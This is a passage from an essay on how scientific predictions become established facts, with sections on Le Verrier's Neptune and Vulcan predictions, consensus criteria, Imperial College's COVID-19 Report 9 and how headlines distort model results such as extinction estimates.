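Meteorologists often check forecasts for a few days ahead by comparing the predicted pattern of high and low pressure with the pattern that occurred, after subtracting what is normal for the date. A score of 100% is a perfect match, and meteorologists generally regard a forecast above 60% as useful and one above 80% as highly accurate. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now scores over 95% for the northern hemisphere three days ahead. Its five-day forecasts passed 80% around 2000. In 2015 the meteorologists Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet reported that forecasts three to ten days ahead had been improving by about a day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast ten years earlier.

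We can establish from past weather forecasts how often such forecasts are right. That is enough for someone deciding whether to harvest a field, but it doesn't make tomorrow's forecast an established fact.

Nobody can build up a record like this for an event that happens once. The planner will get one result in 30 years, and a nuclear waste site has to stay safe for many thousands of years. Modellers can still test parts of the model separately. Climate models, for example, use much the same equations for the movement of air as weather models, so daily forecasts give some support to that part, but almost none to the parts that describe ice sheets, which hardly change in a week.

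### Neptune and Vulcan

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory of gravity to infer two planets that nobody had seen: Neptune, which exists, and Vulcan, which does not.

In the decades after William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, it drifted away from the path that astronomers calculated for it. By the mid-1840s the gap was about 120 arcseconds, according to the philosopher George Smith in *Closing the Loop*. This is about a fifteenth of the apparent width of the Moon. Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune from Berlin, within one degree of that place, as *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* recounts. A planet near the plane of the other orbits could have been anywhere on a 360-degree circle, so a random guess would have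 come that close about once in 180 attempts.

Much of the model was wrong, however. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019) compares the real planet with Le Verrier's prediction and a similar one by the English astronomer John Couch Adams.

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun (Earth's distance = 1) | 36 | 37 | 30 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | 36 | 50 | 17 |
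| Eccentricity of the orbit (circle = 0) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.008 |

A heavy planet far away can disturb Uranus about as much as a lighter one nearby, so Le Verrier's errors in mass and distance partly cancelled out. He was also lucky in his data. George Smith explains that the observations happened to cover the years before and after Uranus passed Neptune in 1821, when the effect of Neptune's pull was clearest. The planet's existence became an established fact in 1846, but the orbit Le Verrier had calculated never did.

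Le Verrier's other puzzle was Mercury's orbit. The orbit is an oval, and its closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, slowly moves round. In 1859 he announced that it was moving about 38 arcseconds a century faster than the known planets could explain. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 43 in 1882. He later calculated, in a fuller analysis, that the perihelion advanced by 575.1 arcseconds a century, of which Newton's theory accounted for 531.7. The unexplained motion is so slow that it would take three million years to complete a full circle, but it was about 20 times Newcomb's margin of error.

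Le Verrier proposed that a planet, or perhaps a group of smaller bodies, circled the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, then wrote to him that he had seen a small dark object cross the Sun in March 1859. Le Verrier visited him that December and announced the discovery early in January 1860. By then he was sure enough of the planet to call it Vulcan (Chapman, 2001, *Le Verrier*). Astronomers searched for it for decades, and a few reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm a sighting because Vulcan does not exist.

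In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, gives the missing 43 arcseconds without any extra planet.

### What could anyone have known before looking?

Both times, Le Verrier started from a real, carefully measured discrepancy and assumed that Newton's theory was correct. His reasoning was, if anything, better supported in 1859, because it had already worked once. George Smith quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg as saying that no such discrepancy "waves a flag" to show that it is the important one. This is Duhem's problem again. Science News' *Trust in gravity isn’t always the best astronomy policy* quotes the cosmologist Ofer Lahav and the philosopher Michela Massimi as saying that it is never clear whether to change the number of planets or the theory.

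An astronomer in 1859 could have noticed that Mercury's orbit revealed less about an unseen planet than Uranus's had. Uranus's deviations from its predicted path had grown and changed over time in a way that depended on where the unknown planet was, so Le Verrier could tell Galle where to point the telescope. Mercury's perihelion moved steadily. The equations in Batygin and colleagues show that this drift fixes only the unseen planet's mass multiplied by the square of its distance from the Sun. A planet three times as heavy as the Earth that circled the Sun every three days could have caused the drift, and so could a planet with roughly a quarter of that mass at twice the distance. The drift also didn't show where the planet was on its orbit.

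This made the Vulcan hypothesis much harder to refute. If Galle had not found Neptune, Le Verrier would have had to explain why, but an astronomer who failed to find Vulcan could blame the Sun's glare or suppose that the mass was spread among bodies too small to see. This difference was a reason to wait for better evidence before calling Vulcan a discovery, but it did not show that Vulcan didn't exist, since a real planet could easily have been just as hard to locate.

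Better evidence gradually accumulated, mostly against hidden matter. In 1895 Newcomb reviewed the proposed explanations and rejected them all, in many cases because the extra mass would have disturbed the other inner planets in ways that nobody observed. He still had to publish tables of Mercury's position, so he slightly changed Newton's law of gravity, in which the force weakens with the square of the distance. He replaced the exponent 2 with 2.00000016. This reproduced Mercury's motion almost perfectly because he had calibrated the exponent to do so. By 1903 Ernest Brown had shown that the Moon's motion ruled out a change that large, and Newcomb's corrections for Venus, the Earth and Mars later turned out to be much too big.

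Einstein had no such number to adjust, so his match was far more impressive than Newcomb's. He did know the answer he wanted, and an earlier version of his theory, from 1913, had given only 18 arcseconds. But general relativity also predicted how much the Sun would bend passing starlight, which nobody had yet measured. Astronomers first did so during the eclipse of 1919, and the results favoured Einstein.

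George Smith argues that a mismatch between calculated and observed orbits did not by itself count against Newton's theory, because the two almost never agreed completely. The test was whether astronomers could find a cause for the mismatch, and whether that cause had other effects they could check. Neptune met this test because it showed a disc in the telescope, had a moon whose motion revealed its mass, and slightly disturbed Saturn as well as Uranus. The only evidence for Vulcan, apart from a few sightings that nobody could repeat, was the discrepancy it had been proposed to explain.

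The discovery of Pluto shows why the extra checks matter. Percival Lowell, an American astronomer, thought that Uranus was still slightly off course and predicted a "Planet X" of about seven Earth masses. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto close to the predicted position. At first this seemed to repeat the discovery of Neptune, but Pluto was six times fainter than expected and showed no disc. Batygin and colleagues put its mass at 0.00218 of the Earth's, about 3,200 times less than Lowell had predicted. The apparent drift in Uranus's orbit disappeared when astronomers used measurements from the Voyager 2 spacecraft to revise Neptune's mass by half a per cent. Pluto was near the predicted position by chance, and anyone who took its discovery as proof of Lowell's model was affirming the consequent.

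Batygin and colleagues count Neptune as the only planet discovered from disturbances in the orbits of other bodies in the solar system. In the same paper, they argue for a second such planet, "Planet Nine", with five to ten times Earth's mass.

### How evidence accumulates

Direct observation did the most to establish that Neptune exists, but a single observation may not be enough, and Lescarbault's wasn't. Other people have to be able to repeat the observation, and what they see has to have the properties the claim requires. Many claims, including most claims about causes, can't be settled by direct observation.

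A successful prediction is stronger evidence for a model when the prediction was risky, meaning that it would probably have failed if the model were wrong. But a false theory can also make a successful risky prediction. In the nineteenth century, the anatomist J. F. Meckel used a mistaken theory of how embryos develop to correctly predict that researchers would find gill slits in the embryos of animals that have no gills. *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science* adds that riskiness is a matter of degree, which makes it hard to say how much a particular success should count.

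Agreement between independent methods is often better evidence than one striking success. Suppose each of three methods has a one-in-ten chance of misleading researchers into accepting a false claim. If their errors are unrelated, all three will mislead them only once in a thousand cases, but if they all depend on the same faulty assumption, the chance may still be one in ten. Three copies of one climate model are therefore little better than one. A laboratory measurement, a satellite and a chemical analysis of the air are much more independent, because it is hard to think of one mistake that would affect them all.

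Critics help find such shared mistakes if they have the data, the skill and a reason to look. The founders of Berkeley Earth had all three when they rebuilt the temperature record, and their result was more convincing because they had doubted the original.

All these kinds of evidence support human-caused warming. In 1859, John Tyndall showed in a laboratory that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation. Satellites have since recorded less heat escaping to space at the wavelengths that carbon dioxide absorbs. The mix of carbon isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of carbon) in the air has changed in the way that burning coal and oil would change it. Measurements from space since the late 1970s show no increase in the Sun's output that could explain the warming.

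In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald used a climate model to calculate that extra carbon dioxide would warm the air near the ground and cool the stratosphere, which begins about 10 to 15 kilometres up. A brighter Sun should warm both. Later measurements showed that the stratosphere had cooled. Ozone loss caused some of that cooling but cannot account for all of it, especially in the upper stratosphere.

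Climate models matter most for estimating how much of the warming people have caused. In 2021 the IPCC put the human contribution by 2010–2019 at between 0.8 and 1.3°C, with a best estimate of 1.07°C. Researchers need models to get these figures, since nobody can observe an Earth without industry. A serious error in the models might change the range, but it would have much less effect on the claim that people have warmed the planet, because so much of the evidence for that claim comes from elsewhere. The IPCC calls the claim "unequivocal" and states it without a confidence level.

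### Vickers's criterion

IPCC authors normally label their findings with a level of confidence, but they can leave the label off an established fact. In *Don’t we all believe in scientific facts?*, Vickers reports that one of them asked where the boundary lies between a fact and "very high confidence". Vickers says the authors have only a shared intuition to guide them. To improve on this, he proposes a criterion of 95% agreement in a large and diverse scientific community. He intends it to be sufficient but not necessary, so a claim that fails the test may still be a fact.

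To apply a 95% threshold for agreement among scientists, someone has to find out what they think. In June 2023 Vickers and other researchers asked 20,085 scientists in 12 countries whether science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19 (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024, *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*). About a third, 6,807, replied. With a threshold this high, it could matter a good deal whether those who didn't reply thought differently from those who did.

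Some people dislike counting opinions at all. Hawks, in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, discusses an editorial by Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, who worries that the public takes "scientific consensus" to mean the result of a poll, and that opponents can then undermine the consensus by presenting a few scientists who disagree. Thorp would rather draw attention to how the evidence converges. Vickers could agree and still point out that few people can assess that evidence themselves.

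Nineteenth-century physics is a more serious problem for Vickers. Newton's theory had by then succeeded for two centuries, and nearly all physicists would presumably have called it a fact that gravity follows Newton's law exactly, which turned out to be false. Vickers replies that these physicists were not diverse enough to meet his criterion, since they were a small number of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. He adds that he may make the criterion as strict as he likes, because he claims only that whatever meets it will last.

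That reply protects the criterion but weakens the evidence for it. Vickers's main argument is that no claim has ever met his test and then been overturned. If he can decide after a claim is overturned that the community was not diverse enough, he can exclude any counterexample. He would also need to show that a more diverse group of physicists would have doubted Newton. He suggests that they might have been more cautious, citing studies in which men were more overconfident than women, but this is speculation. Large, international scientific communities are also fairly recent, so there has not been much time for a claim to meet his criterion and then be overturned.

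The criterion is still a useful rough guide, particularly for narrow claims. The philosopher David Harker objected to calling human-caused climate change an established fact and preferred to speak of a high degree of confidence. Vickers answered that his list of 30 facts did not include anything so broad. It does include the claim that the air contained more carbon dioxide in 2020 than at any time in the previous three million years. Similarly, "smoking causes cancer" can remain an established fact after almost any discovery about how smoking does so.

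The change from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's fits this advice. Physicists gave up the claim that Newton's law holds exactly, but George Smith points out that they kept every physical detail of the solar system that astronomers had used it to identify, including Neptune.

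## What if a prediction changes what people do?

Le Verrier's prediction had no effect on Neptune's orbit, but people can act on a prediction about themselves, which may make it come true or stop it from coming true. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton called the first kind a self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, a rumour spreads that a healthy bank is about to fail, its customers rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because it can't repay everyone at once. He had described the opposite, a self-defeating prediction, in 1936. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that workers would become steadily poorer. Socialists who believed Marx helped workers to organise, which slowed or prevented the decline.

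A forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction. Suppose an epidemic will kill 100,000 people if nobody hears a forecast, and every 1,000 deaths in a published forecast frighten people into precautions that save 600 lives. If F is the forecast, the number of deaths is

D = 100,000 − 0.6F

A forecast of 100,000 deaths leads to 40,000, and a forecast of 40,000 leads to 76,000, but a forecast of 62,500 comes true. Two 1954 papers, one by Herbert Simon and one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecast that comes true exists under fairly general conditions, as long as a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in how people respond. A health minister might still prefer to publish 100,000, because that forecast, though wrong, leads to 22,500 fewer deaths than a forecast of 62,500.

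People's reactions are less likely to make a projection for a stated scenario wrong than a forecast, because the projection can still be correct about a path that the country avoided. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction in a study of how epidemic models alter epidemics. Its main example is the report that Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020.

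### Report 9

In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020), better known as Report 9, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues adapted a simulation they had built to plan for pandemic flu. It simulates individual people, in numbers that match the census, each with a home and perhaps a school or workplace. These people can infect one another, and about a third of infections happen at home, a third at school or work, and a third in the wider community.

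The team assumed that each infected person would infect an average of 2.4 others when nobody is immune, based on how fast the virus had first spread in Wuhan. They also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6 for this figure, called the reproduction number. They estimated that the virus kills 0.9% of the people it infects, with a range of 0.4% to 1.4%, using Chinese data adjusted for Britain's older population. They assumed that 4.4% of infected people need hospital treatment, and that 30% of those need intensive care. They set the start of the simulated epidemic so that its deaths matched those recorded by 14 March.

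If nobody took any precautions, 81% of people caught the virus, and about 510,000 died in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. These figures left out any extra deaths caused by overcrowded hospitals. A reader can roughly check the British figure without the simulation, since 81% of 65 million people is about 53 million, and 0.9% of those is about 474,000. Even the 81% depends mainly on the reproduction number, R₀. In the simplest kind of epidemic model, the share z of people who eventually catch the virus satisfies

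z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

which gives 88% when R₀ is 2.4.

The team then added measures of two kinds. Mitigation slows an epidemic without stopping it, while suppression brings the reproduction number below one, so that cases fall. With a reproduction number of 2.4, the results for Great Britain were:

| Scenario | Deaths |
|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: people with symptoms isolate, their households quarantine, and the over-70s keep their distance | about 250,000 |
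| Suppression: as above, but everyone keeps their distance | 85,000–98,000 |
| Suppression with schools and universities also closed | 8,700–39,000 |

The mitigation measures lasted three months, or four for the over-70s. The suppression figures cover two years, in which the government tightened the rules as intensive care admissions rose and relaxed them as admissions fell. With all the suppression measures in use, social distancing was in force more than 70% of the time. Each range shows how much the outcome depended on acting early.

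One surprising result was that adding school closures to the mitigation measures lowered the peak demand for intensive care but prevented only about 30% of deaths, compared with half for the mitigation measures alone. With schools closed, more people had avoided infection when the measures ended, so the virus could spread among them later.

Even the best mitigation policy would have needed at least eight times as many intensive care beds as Britain could provide. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time", although they wrote that they did not consider its ethical or economic implications. A recommendation to shut down much of a country depends on those implications, which a model of infections can't determine.

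### How the report changed the epidemic

Van Basshuysen and colleagues describe three ways in which Imperial's Report 9 may have affected the epidemic it modelled. The first was through scientific advice. In early March, SAGE, the committee that advised the British government in emergencies, had suggested a range of measures for ministers to choose from. It discussed the report on 16 March and recommended closing schools two days later. One of the report's charts showed demand for intensive care rising far above supply, and some members may not have realised how large the gap was until they saw it.

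The government also changed course, abandoning mitigation on 16 March and adopting nearly all the recommended measures within days. The report was one reason. Another was that evidence from Italy and from British hospitals had just doubled the estimated need for ventilators, as Ferguson later told Members of Parliament.

The third way, which van Basshuysen and colleagues call more speculative, was through the public. If a rule lets people meet one person from outside their household, someone can obey it by seeing a different friend every evening or the same friend every week. People who have just read that hundreds of thousands could die may choose to see the same friend every week. The simulation's results are very sensitive to the parameter for how much social distancing reduces contact. So the published results can make the suppression figures wrong by frightening people into keeping further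 apart.

Van Basshuysen and colleagues therefore want people to judge such models partly by their effects. They compare a modeller to a doctor who warns a smoker that he will probably have a fatal heart attack within ten years. If the smoker quits and lives, nobody thinks less of the doctor. But he might also quit if the doctor had invented the risk, so a change in behaviour doesn't show that the warning was accurate. Van Basshuysen and colleagues accept this, and insist that modellers should never adjust a model to get the reaction they want.

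### How the 510,000 deaths reached the public

The Independent's *Coronavirus* reported that 510,000 people would die in Britain if governments and individuals did nothing. Healthcare Purchasing News (2020) omitted that condition from a headline predicting 2.2 million American deaths.

Other coverage changed the condition attached to the predicted deaths. Axios' *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course on coronavirus* (2020) warned that 510,000 Britons could die if "extreme action isn't taken", but in the model, even the milder mitigation measures halved that number. The World Economic Forum (2020) gave up to 260,000 deaths as the figure for no government action, when this was roughly the result for mitigation. The Sun's headline gave 260,000 deaths "without drastic measures", a condition closer to the report than either of the others, though Full Fact uses the headline as an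 example of a scenario presented like a weather forecast.

Journalists could find the 510,000 figure in the report itself, where Ferguson and colleagues called the scenario "unlikely" but also wrote "we would predict approximately 510,000 deaths". *COVID-19*, Imperial College London's own article about the report, gives only the 250,000 deaths under mitigation. Some experts also failed to separate scenarios from forecasts. In CIDRAP's *Modeling study suggests 18 months of COVID-19 social distancing, much disruption*, the epidemiologist Maciej Boni describes the Imperial model as the most likely scenario anyone had produced.

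Mistakes about a projection's timing can make it look refuted. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, a journal article critical of lockdowns, places the 510,000 deaths "by mid-April". Report 9 projected that intensive care would fill up in April, but that daily deaths would not peak until about three months into the epidemic.

### The "retreat" to 20,000

On 25 March, two days after the British government ordered a lockdown, Ferguson told MPs that deaths were "unlikely to exceed about 20,000" with what was effectively a lockdown. He said the figure came from the report of 16 March and was not a new, detailed projection. The transcript is in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks* (2020).

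Several American outlets reported that Ferguson had changed his mind. TheBlaze, in the headline of *Scientist behind 'gold standard' model that predicted 500K deaths in UK*, reported that he admitted "he was off", and The Daily Wire's *Epidemiologist Behind Highly-Cited Coronavirus Model Drastically Downgrades Projection* made a similar claim. The Washington Times (2020) called his evidence a "startling turnaround" and linked it to the rival Oxford model, in which half the country might already have caught the virus. At the same hearing, Ferguson had told MPs that SAGE had ruled out that model's assumptions.

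The two numbers belong to different rows of the table. Ferguson wrote on Twitter the next day that his estimate of the virus's lethality had not changed and that the virus might spread slightly faster than he had thought (thread reproduced in ForexLive, 2020). The Washington Times reported his objection two days after its first story. National Review, a conservative magazine, also reported that he had not withdrawn the original model. The Daily Economy's *More Sensational Reporting on COVID-19 Estimates* criticised both the journalists who had called the 510,000 a prediction and those who now called the 20,000 a revision. This otherwise careful article misquoted him as having ruled out scenarios "in our paper". According to the transcript, he said "that paper", meaning Oxford's.

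Ferguson's critics would have had a better case against the figure of 20,000 deaths itself. It was near the middle of the range Report 9 gave for a reproduction number of 2.4 and all the suppression measures, and the report's text does not single it out. The model gave 34,000 deaths over two years if the measures began when weekly intensive care cases reached 300, which is roughly when they began in Britain. The UK had recorded about 36,000 deaths by late May. In June, Ferguson told MPs that the toll could reach 50,000 and that a lockdown one week earlier would have at least halved it, The London Economic reported.

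The lockdown happened, but deaths still went well above 20,000. Imperial College London's *Neil Ferguson talks modelling, lockdown and scientific advice with MPs* gives two of his explanations. Travellers from Italy and Spain had brought in 1,500 to 2,000 undetected infections, so the epidemic was further along than his team believed. They had also expected care homes, where about half of the deaths occurred, to be better protected. These may well be the right explanations, but they concern errors in the assumptions, and he can't attribute the underestimate to the scenario not occurring.

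### Testing a scenario that never happened

Researchers can't observe the unmitigated epidemic, but they can check the program, its inputs and its results for scenarios that resemble what happened.

The simplest check is to run the program again. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides files for reproducing the report's tables, and Stephen Eglen issued a certificate for them after an independent check. This is good evidence that the program produced the published numbers, but not that its assumptions were right.

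A harder test compares the model's prediction for the policies Britain adopted with what happened. *Were Lockdowns Justified?* (van Basshuysen and White, 2021) uses the scenario with all four suppression measures, a reproduction number of 2.4 and a trigger of 300 weekly intensive care cases. The model predicted a peak demand of 4,000 intensive care beds in that scenario. At the real peak in April, patients occupied about 3,900 in England alone.

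They call this remarkably accurate, but they chose the row after the outcome was known. With a reproduction number of 2.2 and a trigger of 100 cases, the model gives only 1,600 beds. Britain also closed businesses, which went beyond the four measures. The row they chose was about right for beds but too low for deaths, perhaps because many care home residents died without reaching intensive care.

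A University of Edinburgh team reran Imperial's program for *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* and found that it would have forecast the first wave well with a reproduction number of about 3.5. They chose that value to match deaths that had already happened, so the close match is partly a result of calibration. But a higher value also fits Ferguson's later statement that the epidemic had been doubling every three to four days before lockdown, faster than the five days in the opening phase of Report 9. If the true value was well above 2.4, the figure of 510,000 was probably too low for a country where nobody changed their behaviour. Report 9 already gave 550,000 deaths for a reproduction number of 2.6.

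The risk of death that Imperial assumed was also close to a later estimate based on much better data. The large English antibody survey of summer 2020 estimated the risk at 0.90% outside care homes, almost exactly Imperial's figure.

Comparisons between countries are less conclusive. Critics pointed to Sweden, which had no lockdown. Another group's model, built with some of Imperial's assumptions, had projected over 15,000 Swedish deaths by the end of April 2020 even under strict measures, and the real number was far lower. Van Basshuysen and White reply that this was a different model, so its failure does not count against Imperial's program. They are right, though the failure is still a warning that models sharing inputs can produce very different results. Sweden also could not have tested the unmitigated scenario, because Swedes changed their behaviour too.

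### Did governments rely on it too much?

These checks support the claim that about half a million people would have died if nobody had changed their behaviour. But a minister needed to know how many would die without government orders, and people would have changed their behaviour even then. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that large spontaneous changes were "highly likely" without such orders, but they left these changes out of the model. Studies from the United States later found that many people had reduced their contacts before their governments told them to.

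Leaving out the precautions people take on their own makes a lockdown look more effective than it is. Suppose 510,000 people would die if nobody reacted, 200,000 if people took their own precautions, and 40,000 in a lockdown. (Only the first number is Imperial's.) The lockdown then saves 160,000 lives compared with people's own precautions, but someone who compares it with the scenario where nobody reacts will credit it with saving 470,000.

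Defenders can answer that the case for suppression rested mostly on the finding that hospitals would be overwhelmed even with mitigation, not on the figure of 510,000. But the mitigation scenario also left out spontaneous changes in behavior, so the objection applies there too. A better answer is that nobody in March 2020 knew how large those changes would be. Those changes also depend on how dangerous people think the virus is, and people learned that partly from models.

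In *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, Brennan, Surprenant and Winsberg (2020) argued more broadly that governments' data and models were too poor to justify confining whole populations. A state may not imprison someone without good evidence, even if he turns out to be guilty, and they thought confining a population required a similar standard of proof. They did not argue that milder policies would have been better. They also suspected epidemiologists of leaning towards high estimates, because a scientist suffers more for underestimating a deadly epidemic than for overestimating one.

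Van Basshuysen and White answer that the critics got some facts wrong. The critics had cited the World Health Organization's fatality rate of 3.4% as an example of inflated early figures, but that was the share of *reported* cases that ended in death. Imperial had used a rate of 0.9% of all infections. Van Basshuysen and White also doubt that the ordinary standard of proof can apply in an emergency, since a government that waited for such evidence could not act in time.

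The critics replied that this didn't address their question, which was whether leaders had good enough reasons when they acted. They are right that the model's later success with hospital beds can't answer that, because relying on a poor model is a poor decision even if it turns out well.

The decision is better judged by what ministers could have known in March. At the bottom of Imperial's published range, the virus killed 0.4% of infected people instead of 0.9%. If the need for intensive care fell in proportion, mitigation would have required about 3.6 times the available beds instead of eight. Ferguson told MPs on 25 March that the planned expansion of hospitals had reduced the eightfold gap to about threefold. At the lower death rate, mitigation would then have required about 1.3 times the available beds. Intensive care would still have been overwhelmed, but only narrowly, and people's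 own precautions might have closed the gap. Ministers had a reasonable case for acting quickly, but a much weaker one for treating 510,000 deaths as the alternative to a lockdown, or for continuing the lockdown without better evidence once the immediate danger had passed.

### A forecast that failed

Some modellers projected that the UK might reach 50,000 daily cases in October 2020 without new measures. Cases did not reach that level, and some critics blamed the modellers. Full Fact calls this criticism nonsensical, since the government had imposed pub curfews and told people to work from home partly because of the projections.

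Ferguson had no such defence the following summer. On 18 July 2021, the day before England lifted most of its remaining restrictions, he said it was "almost inevitable" that the country would reach 100,000 cases a day. The restrictions ended as planned, but reported cases had just peaked at around 55,000 a day and fell by about half within two weeks. The UK did pass 100,000 that December, but by then a new variant, Omicron, was spreading.

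His statement was a forecast, because its only condition was a policy that the government had already announced and then carried out. It was also very confident. A forecaster who calls 20 events almost inevitable might expect one not to happen, so a single miss counts against his methods but does not show that they were bad.

People's reaction to the forecast can't have made it wrong either. People usually test positive several days after they catch the virus, so infections must have started falling before Ferguson spoke. He admitted in August that he had been "off". He explained that people had mixed unusually often during the Euro 2020 football tournament and that contacts had then dropped quickly. The final was on 11 July, a week before his forecast.

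## What do headlines change in a model's claim?

Ferguson's prediction of 100,000 cases a day was a forecast when he made it, but other results become forecasts only when someone shortens them for a headline. A model's claim may come with a condition, a range and definitions, which are hard to fit into a headline of about ten words. Five changes recur in headlines about models. The examples in this table come from The New York Times, The Telegraph, The Washington Post, Fast Company's South African site and the Mail & Guardian.

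| Change | What the researchers claimed | The headline |
|---|---|---|
| A condition disappears | Nobody should test standard gene drives in regions where the target species lives | "'Gene Drives' Are Too Risky for Field Trials, Scientists Say" |
| A scenario becomes a forecast | In a worst case meant for planners, 85,000 people die over the winter | "Britain's death toll 'could hit 85,000 in second Covid wave'" |
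| One end of a range stands for all of it | With moderate warming, 15–37% of the species studied will be on course for extinction by 2050 | "Warming May Threaten 37% of Species by 2050" |
| Exposure becomes an event | AI systems can perform skills that account for 11.7% of US wages | "How AI is set to replace 11% of US jobs" |
| An assumption becomes a finding | If there are 3.3 million species, 37% of them is about 1.2 million | "One million species lost by 2050" |

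One headline can make several of these changes. "One million species lost by 2050" also leaves out the amount of warming and turns a risk into an event.

A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population. In the National Academy of Sciences' *Communicating Uncertainty* (2018), the entomologist Fred Gould compares the headlines about two new gene drive papers with the papers' abstracts. One research team had objected to testing "standard" drives in regions where the target species lives. The objection did not cover drives designed to stay in one area or die out, or tests in places the species has never reached, but the New York Times headline covers every gene drive everywhere. Quanta's headline, "New Model Warns About CRISPR Gene Drives in the Wild", is no longer than the Times headline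 and makes clear that the warning comes from a model. Gould thought the researchers were also too alarmist, since the best drive so far had not spread effectively even in the laboratory.

The figure of 85,000 deaths came from a reasonable worst-case scenario that British officials had prepared in the summer of 2020. Full Fact cites the Telegraph headline as an example of presenting a model's output like a weather forecast. The officials had never offered the figure as a forecast, although the UK did record about 85,000 deaths between September and the end of March, partly because a more infectious variant appeared.

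### Ranges

In July 2020 Mail Online, the Mirror and The Telegraph reported that the lockdown might cause 200,000 extra deaths. They said delays to treatment could kill up to 25,000 people in the first six months and another 185,000 in the longer term. The report they covered gave a range of 12,000 to 25,000 for the first six months, and Full Fact found that none of the three articles mentioned the lower figure. All three also said the recession could cause as many as 12,000 avoidable deaths a year, but only The Telegraph made clear that this was the top of a range that began at 600.

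The missing 12,000 makes little difference to the headline, because using it would lower the total only from 210,000 to 197,000. The missing 600 matters much more, because someone comparing the harm done by a recession with that of a virus would want to know that the higher estimate was 20 times the lower one. Readers can tell from "up to" that a number is a maximum, but not how far below it the true figure might be.

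Newspapers can also pick the lowest number. Fiona Fox, who runs the Science Media Centre, told Full Fact that papers opposed to restrictions reported the smallest figure they could find, while papers that wanted more restrictions did the opposite.

In *Making Sense of Uncertainty*, a Sense About Science guide by scientists and journalists, the journalist Michael Hanlon advises against giving any single precise number when the range is very broad. But journalists can't report a range that nobody has published. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed US laws will cost, gives a single figure for the next ten years with no measure of its uncertainty. The economist Charles Manski complained about this at the National Academy's colloquium and calls it "incredible certitude". He suspects that the office's analysts think members of Congress can't cope with ranges, and he worries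 that people who take such numbers at face value will eventually stop trusting any of them.

### A million species

In January 2004 the ecologist Chris Thomas and his colleagues published a study in *Nature* that estimated how many species climate change might drive to extinction. It covered 1,103 species of animals and plants from regions that make up about a fifth of the Earth's land.

According to Zimmer (2004), in *Never Mind That Boiling Kettle…*, the team first worked out each species' climate envelope, the range of temperature, moisture and other conditions in which it now lives. They then used climate projections to map where those conditions would exist in 2050. A species that spreads quickly might reach all of that area, while one that spreads slowly might survive only where its old and new ranges overlap. The team calculated results for both cases.

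To get from lost range to extinctions, they used the species–area relationship. Ecologists have found that larger areas contain more species, in roughly the proportion

S = cA^z

where S is the number of species, A is the area, and c and z are numbers that ecologists estimate from field surveys. If the area shrinks to A′, the share of species that eventually disappears is

1 − (A′/A)^z

Thomas's team set z at 0.25. At that value, halving the area eliminates 16% of species, and removing 90% of it eliminates 44%. The result depends on z, so halving the area eliminates 10% of species if z is 0.15 and 22% if z is 0.35.

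The formula describes many species that share one shrinking habitat, but in the study every species had its own range. The team therefore tried three ways of applying it to the separate ranges, which can give very different answers. Suppose one species keeps its entire range of 900 square kilometres and another loses its entire range of 100. Adding up the ranges gives a loss of 10%, which the formula converts into the extinction of 2.6% of species. Averaging the two species' losses, 0% and 100%, gives 50%, which the formula converts into 16%. Applying the formula to each species separately and then averaging the results gives 50%.

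With the team's real data, the three methods agreed better. For moderate warming, they gave 15–20% if species could move to wherever the climate suited them, and 26–37% if they could not move. Zimmer wrote that all three tests gave the same results, which slightly overstates their agreement. But the published range, 15–37%, was wide mostly because the team did not know how well species can move.

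The 37% in the Washington Post headline is therefore the model's result if no species can move and the researchers use the least favourable of the three methods. The article, Gugliotta's *Warming May Threaten 37% of Species by 2050* (2004), opened with the full range of 15 to 37%, but applied it to "living species" in general, although the study covered a sample from certain regions.

### Committed to extinction

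Thomas and his colleagues estimated how many species would be "committed to extinction" by 2050, not how many would be extinct by then. A species is committed to extinction when so little suitable range remains that it will eventually die out. For example, a stand of old trees that no longer produces seedlings may live for another century, but it will disappear unless something changes. Zimmer cites studies of African and Asian forests in which species took 50 years or more to vanish after people cut the forest into fragments. Thomas later told the journalist Ishani Ganguli that some of the species would be extinct by 2050 and that most would be in decline.

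Many newspapers gave 2050 as the date of the extinctions. The table's last headline is the Mail & Guardian's *One million species lost by 2050* (2004). Brown's *An unnatural disaster* (2004), in the Guardian, had the subheading "1 in 10 animals and plants extinct by 2050". According to the Mail & Guardian's text, past emissions had already made the loss of that one in ten irreversible, which is a claim about what causes the extinctions, not when they happen.

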